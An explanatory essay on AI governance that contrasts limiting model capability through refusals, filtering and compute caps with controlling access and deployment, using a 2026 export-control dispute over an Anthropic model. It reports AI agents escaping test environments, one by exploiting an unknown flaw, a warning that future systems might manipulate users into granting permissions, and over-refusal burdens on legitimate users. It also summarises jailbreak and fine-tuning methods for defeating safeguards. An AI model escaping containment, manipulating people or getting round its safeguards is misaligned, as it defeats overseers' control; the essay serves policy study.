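# Limiting what AI models can do or where they may act: capability restraint and controllability in AI governance

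## What is being limited: ability, willingness, permission and place

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and engineering practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Much of it consists of limits, which developers can set in two broad ways. They can limit the AI itself so that it cannot or will not help with something dangerous, which is called capability restraint. Or they can leave the AI's abilities intact and restrict their use to approved people, tools and computers, with someone watching who can stop the work. The second approach depends on controllability, which is roughly how much control people keep over an AI while it runs.

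"The AI" can mean a model, a system or an agent, and the difference matters when setting limits. A model is a trained program that uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the model together with whatever a company builds around it, including standing instructions, filters, user accounts and logs. An agent is a system that plans and carries out steps through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for organisations that use agents, divides a single agent into its model, tools, instructions and memory. A limit can be placed in any of these parts. If the developer publishes the parameters, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter outside the developer's control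 and without the original system's filters and user accounts.

### Four things a rule can limit

A government that wants to stop AI from helping people break into computers could write a rule that limits a model's capability. Capability means what a model can accomplish when nothing holds it back, as distinct from what it is willing or permitted to do. Developers lower it by changing the model's training or parameters. For example, they filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase particular knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

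A model may decline to do something it is able to do. "Willing" here refers to a trained tendency and doesn't imply that a model wants anything. In a refusal, a model or a filter around it declines a request because of its content, but the model keeps the ability to do what was asked. Developers train models to refuse by using examples of declined requests, and many add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

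The rule might instead restrict who can use an ability, leaving the model itself unchanged. Under verified-user access, people or organisations can use a restricted ability only after someone has checked their identity and purpose. A hospital's security team could then use an ability that is unavailable to an anonymous account.

Affordances are the tools, connections and resources through which an AI system can affect anything outside itself. A permission lets the system use an affordance on a stated target. For example, an agent with a code runner may be permitted to run code on only one named machine. An agent's authorised space is the set of systems, data and tools within which it may act, and barriers outside the model enforce it. Containment means keeping the system's effects inside that space.

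Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes nearly the same main distinction. Apollo, which studies deception and loss of control in advanced AI, treats capability and propensity (what a model tends to do) as intrinsic to a system, and deployment context, affordances and permissions as extrinsic. It recommends working on the extrinsic side now because it considers capability-based governance not yet mature enough to be systematic. It says an organisation should ask whether a task needs a given affordance at all, then limit permissions to the minimum the task requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. Apollo also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. Its list omits the user's identity, which fits Apollo's focus on AI escaping human control more than on people misusing it.

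Capability restraint means governing AI by limiting what a model can or will do, either by leaving an ability out or through refusals. Controllability is the degree to which people can set the bounds of a system's actions, see what it does, halt it and undo the effects. A system can be strong on some of these and weak on others. For example, people may be able to watch and halt a payment agent easily but unable to recover money it has already sent. An emergency stop, which is a prepared means to slow, suspend or shut down a system quickly, improves only the ability to halt it. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) have a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how people observe a system's state and its changes, how control is transferred and what resources that takes, how to react to uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify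 and validate the arrangement.

A rough way to tell these approaches apart is to keep the wording of a request the same and change who sends it or which machine it concerns. If the outcome changes, there is a control on people or place. If it doesn't, the limit is probably in the model or in a filter that reads content. The test fails in the common case where a model refuses at first but complies after the user pastes in a letter of authorisation, because the model's willingness then depends on a claim about ownership that it cannot check.

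Most real arrangements combine several limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of practice by an industry body of leading developers, has separate headings for limiting capability, shaping behaviour, detecting and blocking dangerous use, and controlling access. The access heading covers both who can use a model, through identity checks, and where it runs, through sandboxing, which means running an AI in a sealed-off environment. The Forum says developers layer these measures and may use more of one to rely less on another, so a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer restrictions on access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds a similar mix of limits on access and on the model itself.

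In these policies, the word "capability" usually refers to what triggers safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common procedure. The developer sets a threshold, such as an ability that could enable serious harm, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. The procedure does not require the developer to reduce the ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer can leave its abilities intact and release it only to verified users.

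The arguments for safety divide along similar lines. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is totally unable to cause one, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. These arguments rest on ability, outside control and willingness respectively, so the kind of limit a developer picks determines what it has to prove. For much more powerful AI, the paper adds a fourth argument, deference to credible AI advisors, which doesn't correspond to any of the four limits.

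### A server and a microbe

An online retailer might ask an AI agent to find a flaw in the retailer's server and prove that the flaw is real. To prove it, the agent has to break in, because a list of suspected weaknesses does not show which ones an intruder could use. This skill is dual-use, meaning it can be used for protection or harm, and a thief could word the request the same way the owner would.

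If the model refuses, the company learns nothing and the flaw stays until someone else finds it. The refusal does protect other people, because an attacker might have made the same request about their servers, but it leaves the company worse off.

If the model lacks the skill, the agent tries, fails and reports that it found nothing. In one respect this is worse than a refusal, because the company may take the report as evidence that its server is secure.

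With verified-user access, the company shows who it is and that it owns the server, and the agent goes ahead. The identity check should stop an anonymous intruder. But the check doesn't limit what the agent touches once it starts, and a clumsy proof on the live server could take the shop offline or expose customers' records.

The company could also confine the agent to a test copy of the server, with invented customers and no connection to the real one. The agent can break anything in the copy, and the company uses the results to fix the live server. The real customers are safe as long as the copy stays isolated. But an attacker who obtains the same software can also build a copy and rehearse on it, which is a good reason to check who is using the agent as well.

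When someone asks a model for instructions that would make a disease-causing microbe more dangerous, the answer itself is the hazard. A test copy doesn't help, because once a person has read the answer, nobody can take the knowledge back. The remaining options are to keep the ability out of the model, have the model refuse, or check who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly classes biological weapons, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, as "information threats". Leaving the ability out has a drawback here too. In the Forum's example, training data on biological sequences and pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a pathogen.

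The two requests also differ in how easily a legislator could write a rule for them. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of a council on AI, lists behaviours that a law might forbid to AI systems outright, including breaking into computers and advising on weapons of mass destruction. Breaking into a computer is objectionable because it is unauthorised, and someone can check authorisation by looking up whether the company owns the server. Advice on weapons is harder to define, they write, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A paragraph that is useless to a novice may supply what a trained biologist still needs.

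The contrast is not sharp. If the online shop runs widely used software, the agent's report on the flaw is itself dangerous, since it would help an intruder break into other sites that use it. And a biology agent that orders materials from a supplier acts through an affordance, which its operator can withdraw. In each case, it matters whether the harm requires a further step by the system that people could still block.

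### Competing senses of "capability"

Writers on AI use "capability" in several incompatible ways, and some of the best-known uses cut straight across the contrast between restraint and controllability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divided the ways of keeping a highly intelligent AI safe into capability control and motivation selection. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a reading group on the book, summarises capability control as avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do, though not all the methods under that heading are capability restraint. Boxing limits place by confining the AI physically or by narrowing the flow of information, in the extreme case to yes-or-no answers on a text terminal. Stunting lowers ability through slower hardware, less memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires shut the project down if the AI tries to breach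 its box, if its abilities approach a certain level, or if its internal processing changes suspiciously. Tripwires belong to controllability because they work by watching and halting, even when people are watching for a new ability.

Incentives, the remaining method, hardly limit ability at all. John Danaher, whose 2014 summary of the chapter appeared on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, thought they overlapped with motivation selection. In the version he found most interesting, the AI's final goal is to receive secret sequences of numbers, which its makers hold and can destroy. The first sequence might give the AI 99 per cent of the most satisfaction it could obtain, the next 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. The AI then has little reason to risk the next sequence for the sake of many later ones, so it has a reason not to misuse its abilities, though it keeps all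 of them.

Bostrom's capability control includes boxing, which is a means of controllability, but leaves out trained refusals, which fit better under motivation selection. His doubts about each method apply to present systems however the methods are classified. In Danaher's account, stunting an AI too much leaves an ordinary dumb program, while stunting it too little leaves an AI that can overcome the handicap. A box needs human gatekeepers, whom a clever AI could trick, and it makes the AI less useful. Tripwires that keep halting a project may tempt impatient developers to undermine them.

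Joe Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" in a different sense. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), it means society's ability to steer, slow or pause the development of more powerful AI when safety requires it. His examples include limits on computing power, agreements between developers and enforcement by governments. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by many acting together. He classes progress in controlling an AI's motivations and restricting its options for rogue behaviour as "safety progress". Refusals and authorised spaces would both fall into that category, so his term barely overlaps with the one defined above.

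People who build agents often use "capability" to mean an action. Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as the actions an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it can access, such as running code, making payments or operating a mouse and keyboard. This lets them attach controls to types of action rather than to tools, since new tools appear too fast for an organisation to write a rule for each one, and a single tool can allow many different actions. In this sense, disconnecting the payment service removes a capability, although the model's own ability is unchanged.

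In an even older sense, from computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives a program the right to use it. Revoking a capability in this sense means withdrawing a permission. A security engineer told to "remove the agent's capability to attack the server" might therefore revoke a token, and an agent developer might disconnect a tool. A machine-learning team might retrain the model, which is the only one of the three responses that counts as capability restraint.

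### From harmful text to unauthorised action

These distinctions mattered less in practice when AI mostly produced text, because the obvious remedy for a dangerous answer was to stop the model from giving it. Agents can do damage without telling anyone anything dangerous. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the environments where their developers were testing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* concluded from these incidents that controlling what a model knows is no longer enough, and that organisations must also control what it can reach, which permissions it has and how those permissions are enforced.

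A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews separates the language model's ability from the autonomy, connections to real systems, and rights of access and execution that people add to it. The commentator argues that developers gave models all three and can take them back, so people who want to slow AI development because the models have grown too powerful are wrong about the cause. He accepts that the models' own ability might be dangerous too, but wants to see the evidence first. Much of this is persuasive, because the same image-recognition technique finds lesions when engineers connect it to a medical scanner and targets when they connect it to a weapon.

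The argument is weaker where it treats ability and place as independent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents reached outside systems through a misconfigured test environment, a mistake that more careful engineering could have prevented, whereas OpenAI's model found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI's barrier failed because of the model's ability, and an environment that contains one model may not contain a more capable successor.

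## Refusals: making the model decline

A refusal doesn't change what a model is able to do, so, like a barrier around an agent, it may work for one model and fail for a more capable one. Developers still rely on refusals because they let a company offer one product to the public without checking who each user is. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026, with unusually strict refusals on computer security. Three days later, after a report of a way around those refusals, the US government restricted the model.

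### How developers produce a refusal

Developers start by training the model on examples of declined requests until it usually refuses similar ones, though it can still fail to refuse any given request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Fable 5, describes a test of Mythos 5, a version of the same model, with the outside filters switched off. Anthropic sent it single, plain harmful requests in sixteen policy areas and seven languages, and about 97 per cent of the replies gave no help with the harm. The model also declined about 3 in 10,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5 weighed whole conversations as well as single messages. In a test on covert influence campaigns, for example, it declined requests because of what its earlier answers had already supplied.

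The second layer is a filter separate from the model's own replies. Fable 5's filter for computer security has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working), screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules, variations resembling the bypasses it feared most, and attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because they make large-scale abuse possible.

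The model can do some of the work before such a filter stops it. In Anthropic's test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

Developers also choose what happens after a request is blocked. The model can simply refuse, or the developer can send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, then handles the request, and the user is told. Anthropic reported in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The filters cover computer security, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). A further filter covers building advanced AI models. Anthropic was unsure where the danger began in biology and chemistry, so at launch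 it sent most requests in those fields to the weaker model.

The last layer works after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days and looks for misuse that shows only across many requests. A developer that finds misuse can ban the account. A ban is strictly a limit on access, but it supports refusals because a person who keeps probing them risks losing the service. Bans work poorly against anyone who can open more accounts. Techzine, an IT news site, mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba amassed tens of thousands of illicit accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

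None of these layers removes any capability from the model. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to a small group of vetted partners with the security filters lifted. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into a working exploit, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. Fable 5's filters have to block that extra capability. In September, Anthropic described the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released, so the filters have more to block.

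### What has to be true for refusals to work

The argument for governing AI by refusal depends on four premises: that a filter or a model can recognise a dangerous request from its content, that the refusal holds when someone tries to get around it, that the person refused cannot easily get the same ability elsewhere, and that the burden on legitimate users is acceptable.

It is doubtful that a model can recognize a harmful request about the retailer's server from its content. This is more plausible for a request about the microbe, because few members of the public have a good reason to ask about it.

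In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the best case for accepting the inconvenience of refusals. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public an unfiltered Mythos 5, which is what people annoyed by the filters compare Fable 5 with. Without the filters, the public would have had Opus 4.8 all of the time, whereas now they get it about 5 per cent of the time. The argument is sound for the average user but weaker for people whose whole job falls inside the filtered subjects, such as network defenders.

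The remaining two premises are about facts that people can measure, and since 2025 several organisations have tried.

### How long a refusal holds

Bypassing a model's refusals is commonly called jailbreaking. Testers distinguish a narrow jailbreak, which works for one task or kind of answer, from a universal one, which works for most or all of what the safeguards block.

The broadest independent evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems over two years and found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some kinds of request, one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort to bypass as those of another model released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives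 clearest picture yet* explains that this compares the time needed to find a universal bypass, which rose from minutes to several hours. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, gave matching times of about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

Davies found that this progress had little to do with models becoming more capable, since differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Resistance depended more on whether a company had invested in blocking a particular kind of request. Bypassing the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Across the latest models from different companies, Davies found times ranging from roughly 30 minutes to 5 hours. The claim that a model "refuses" dangerous requests is therefore close to meaningless unless it includes the subject of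 the requests, who tested the model and how many hours they spent.

Anthropic published several measurements of this kind for Fable 5. It built a set of attack tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system, that were easy enough for older Claude models to usually complete. If testers then failed to get a task done, it was because of the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model.

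Anthropic first had an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with anything, try to get models to do these tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns per attempt and could go back and try again after a block. It got Opus 4.7 with its ordinary safeguards to complete 73 per cent of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent, and Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent.

Human testers did even worse in a public contest that Anthropic ran with GraySwan. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to around 1,000 hours of work. They found two narrow bypasses, both on simpler tasks, and no universal one. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and produced no bypasses. Anthropic acknowledges that the public contest used Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, not Fable 5, and that participants could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation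 after a block, as a real attacker would want to do.

Specialists got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had a method that worked against an earlier version of the filters. It spent five days adapting the method to the launch version, and then got Opus 4.8, running behind Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a Firefox flaw. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed.

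The UK AI Security Institute did best, with its testers taking only a few hours to develop a bypass that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole long task. The Institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

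The Institute's testers developed their own attack, while another outside partner tried 30 publicly known bypasses on single harmful requests and got no compliance. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. A filter that stops every published technique may still fail against a new one, and a serious attacker will bring something new. The contests also counted a bypass only when the model finished a whole task, whereas the Institute reported single answers and partial progress. Since Anthropic designed or commissioned most of the other tests, the Institute's findings deserve more weight than the contest totals.

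Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but does not claim they are unbreakable. It replies to critics that imperfect safeguards can still work in layers, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. An attacker has to get past the model's training and the filter, and then go unnoticed by the people and programs that review the traffic. Each failed attempt leaves a record. In the launch post, Anthropic said it aimed to make the remaining bypasses slow and difficult enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

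This reply works against people who would spend only an afternoon on a bypass, who are probably most of those who try. It is weaker against a criminal group that expects to earn millions from a break-in, for whom five days of skilled work is a small expense. It is also weaker once someone publishes a universal bypass, because others can then use it with almost no effort until the developer repairs the filter. Catching misuse afterwards helps only where the harm takes many steps. In the microbe example, one good answer might be enough, so a bypass that yields only single answers could be a minor problem in computer security but a grave one in biology.

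### Whether the ability is available elsewhere

Even a perfectly reliable refusal would protect nobody if the person refused could get the same help from another model. Open-weight models are the main worry. Davies found them 15 times easier to bypass than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data, estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models at the end of 2025.

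*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the estimate that open models lag closed ones by some months as widely cited but open to challenge. RUSI nonetheless thinks the gap has narrowed sharply. It says some open models are approaching the best closed ones on tests of cyber skill, though closed models are still better at the deepest reasoning about exploits. It adds that the software around a model and the user's skill matter a great deal. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025 by building its own tools around a commercially available model.

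The premise therefore holds only for the most advanced abilities, and only temporarily. The delay that refusals create is useful if software companies use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally capable tools. Techzine expects models of Mythos's class to be freely available within a few years and sees no way for the United States to make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek follow American standards. If that is right, the main effect of refusals in American models will be to delay misuse.

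A developer also gains nothing by refusing tasks that an open-weight model already does well, and it still annoys its users. This point was central to the dispute over Fable 5.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

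Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. He relied on export-control law, including a power to act when technology might reach foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, considers this new in two ways. The department had not treated an AI model itself as a controlled item before, and for years it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export.

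Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had watched a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

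*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The 12 June statement had not mentioned this code, so the later account describes a somewhat more serious incident.

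Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos and had only let through requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the filter blocks to make it more likely to catch harmful ones.

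Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown describe a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. The two accounts differ on whether the flaws were already known and how much of the model's ability the bypass opened up.

Many outsiders took Anthropic's side. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restriction, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Techzine also judged the bypass minor, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. The comparison with weaker models is persuasive about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but less so about what someone might have obtained by pushing the same method further, because repeating a technique's first results on other models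 doesn't show its limit.

In explaining its decision, the administration claimed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's group for testing AI. He also said that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

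Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not CAISI's own publication. It need not contradict Kessler, because safeguards can be stronger than any others in use and still be too weak for the abilities they are meant to restrain.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

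In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company conceded that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government early access to models and their safeguards, and telling it about significant bypasses.

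### When a regulator relies on refusals

Anthropic protested that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one. Yao Xu and Guo Borui point out in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that presenting the bypass as a feature of all advanced models limited the damage to Anthropic's reputation shortly before a possible stock-market listing. But the UK AI Security Institute had already reported vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so the claim doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. A regulator that acts on any bypass must therefore stop every release or choose among companies on some other ground.

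If every refusal fails eventually, perhaps a developer should not release a model to the public when the ability that its refusals are meant to block is dangerous enough. The answer depends on how much of that ability a typical bypass exposes, and in June 2026 there was no agreed scale for measuring this.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to what users can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that Amazon reported would score low for the gain over existing tools.

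Because the scale compares a bypass with whatever else is available, the score falls each time a stronger open-weight model appears, even if the bypass hasn't changed. That is reasonable as a measure of added danger, but it means a regulator has to keep testing other companies' models to judge the one in question. It also matters who does the scoring, since a developer has an interest in low scores. Techzine noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners.

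Anthropic's repair blocks one technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, which shows that the company fixed the reported fault. It is little evidence that the model would withstand the next technique, and the Institute's testers had needed only hours to develop theirs. To find out how well refusals hold, a regulator would have to commission new attacks at regular intervals, from people the developer does not choose, and publish what result would count as failure. The government did none of this openly before it acted. RUSI argues that without a common standard each company ends up negotiating its terms alone, and members of Congress from both parties raised similar complaints with Kessler.

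The restriction was also poorly matched to the flaw. A bypass works equally well for Americans and foreigners, yet the letter allowed every American to keep using Fable 5. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic had built the product to work without knowing who its users were. Once the government doubted the refusals, there was no more selective control to fall back on. Mythos 5 has fewer refusals, yet the government cleared it four days before Fable 5, for organisations that the government could name.

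## Leaving dangerous ability out of the model

The stronger form of capability restraint keeps a dangerous ability out of the model itself. If Fable 5 had been unable to write exploits, nobody would have needed to ask how long its filters could block them. Developers can try to keep an ability out by filtering the training data or by removing knowledge after training. Governments can cap the computing power used to train any model. Developers can also halt or slow development when their models approach a dangerous ability, until they know how to handle it.

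These methods work only if people can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones, if training determines what a model will be able to do, and if everyone able to build such a model complies. Filtering depends most on being able to separate the abilities, while caps and pauses depend most on compliance.

### Filtering the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast collection of text. If the collection contains almost nothing about making pathogens more infectious, the model should learn almost nothing about it. Unlearning instead takes a finished model and trains it further until it does badly on the unwanted subject. This tends to hide the knowledge more than remove it. Anyone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on material they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien,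 Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone earlier safeguards that developers added after training.

Their own experiment tested whether filtering lasts longer. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered one. The strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

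To measure the result, the team used a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy test for knowledge of biological weapons. A model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

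The filtered models also still largely lacked knowledge of the removed subjects after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens about them. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

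O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training material. The questions and documents they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble.

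Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, the researchers also blanked them out.

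Blanking worked best, leaving the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology and had no detectable effect on their ability in other subjects.

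The removal was also harder to undo than unlearning. At the largest size, the blanked model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover its medical ability as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can be trained to refuse medical questions even after medical material has been filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, possibly because unfamiliar material stands out. This contradicts the concern that a model that knows no medicine will not recognise a medical question and so cannot be trained to refuse it. But filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes a whole field probably cannot then train the model to treat its branches differently.

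Any filter makes mistakes, and larger models learn more from fewer examples, so a small amount of overlooked text might bring the ability back. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method meant to tolerate such mistakes by steering what the model learns about a subject during training into a reserved group of parameters, which the developer later removes. The researchers used it to remove one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some text was mislabeled, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest.

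These results may not carry over to the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but the largest model they tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were weaker than other open models of the same size. These experiments show that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of modest models, but it is still unclear whether a very capable model could infer the missing facts from the remaining training data.

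### What a filter can separate

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, presumably because a model can learn these from almost any part of the internet. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

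If that is right, filtering training data should work better for limiting dangerous knowledge of biology than for limiting hacking skill. The facts that would make a pathogen more dangerous may appear in relatively few papers. Finding a flaw in the retailer's server draws on ordinary programming, and removing everything about how software fails would make the model worse at programming. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tried to remove hacking skill, but it is a reason to doubt that filtering the training data could have replaced Fable 5's security filters.

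Even for the microbe, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test as their target and deliberately filtered too much. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a company that did the same would be deciding how much help to deny vaccine researchers without knowing exactly what help its model could have given them.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well, and an agent with a search tool might find such a passage on its own. They point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, so the model may add little. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passages, so there is good reason to combine it with filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood testers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied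 the text.

This weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. The company could give a vaccine laboratory the full ability by granting it access to the database, and could later withdraw that access. An anonymous user who got past the model's refusals would still lack the database, so the model could give them much less help.

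### Capping computing power

A cap on computing power limits all abilities at once, so there is no need to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Anthony Aguirre proposes such a cap in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, his essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines very high capability, autonomy and generality.

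Aguirre proposes limiting the total computing behind any model output, including the model's training, to 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The computing used to produce outputs also could not exceed 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Some laws already use training compute to decide which developers have duties, but Aguirre's upper limits would ban any model that exceeded them.

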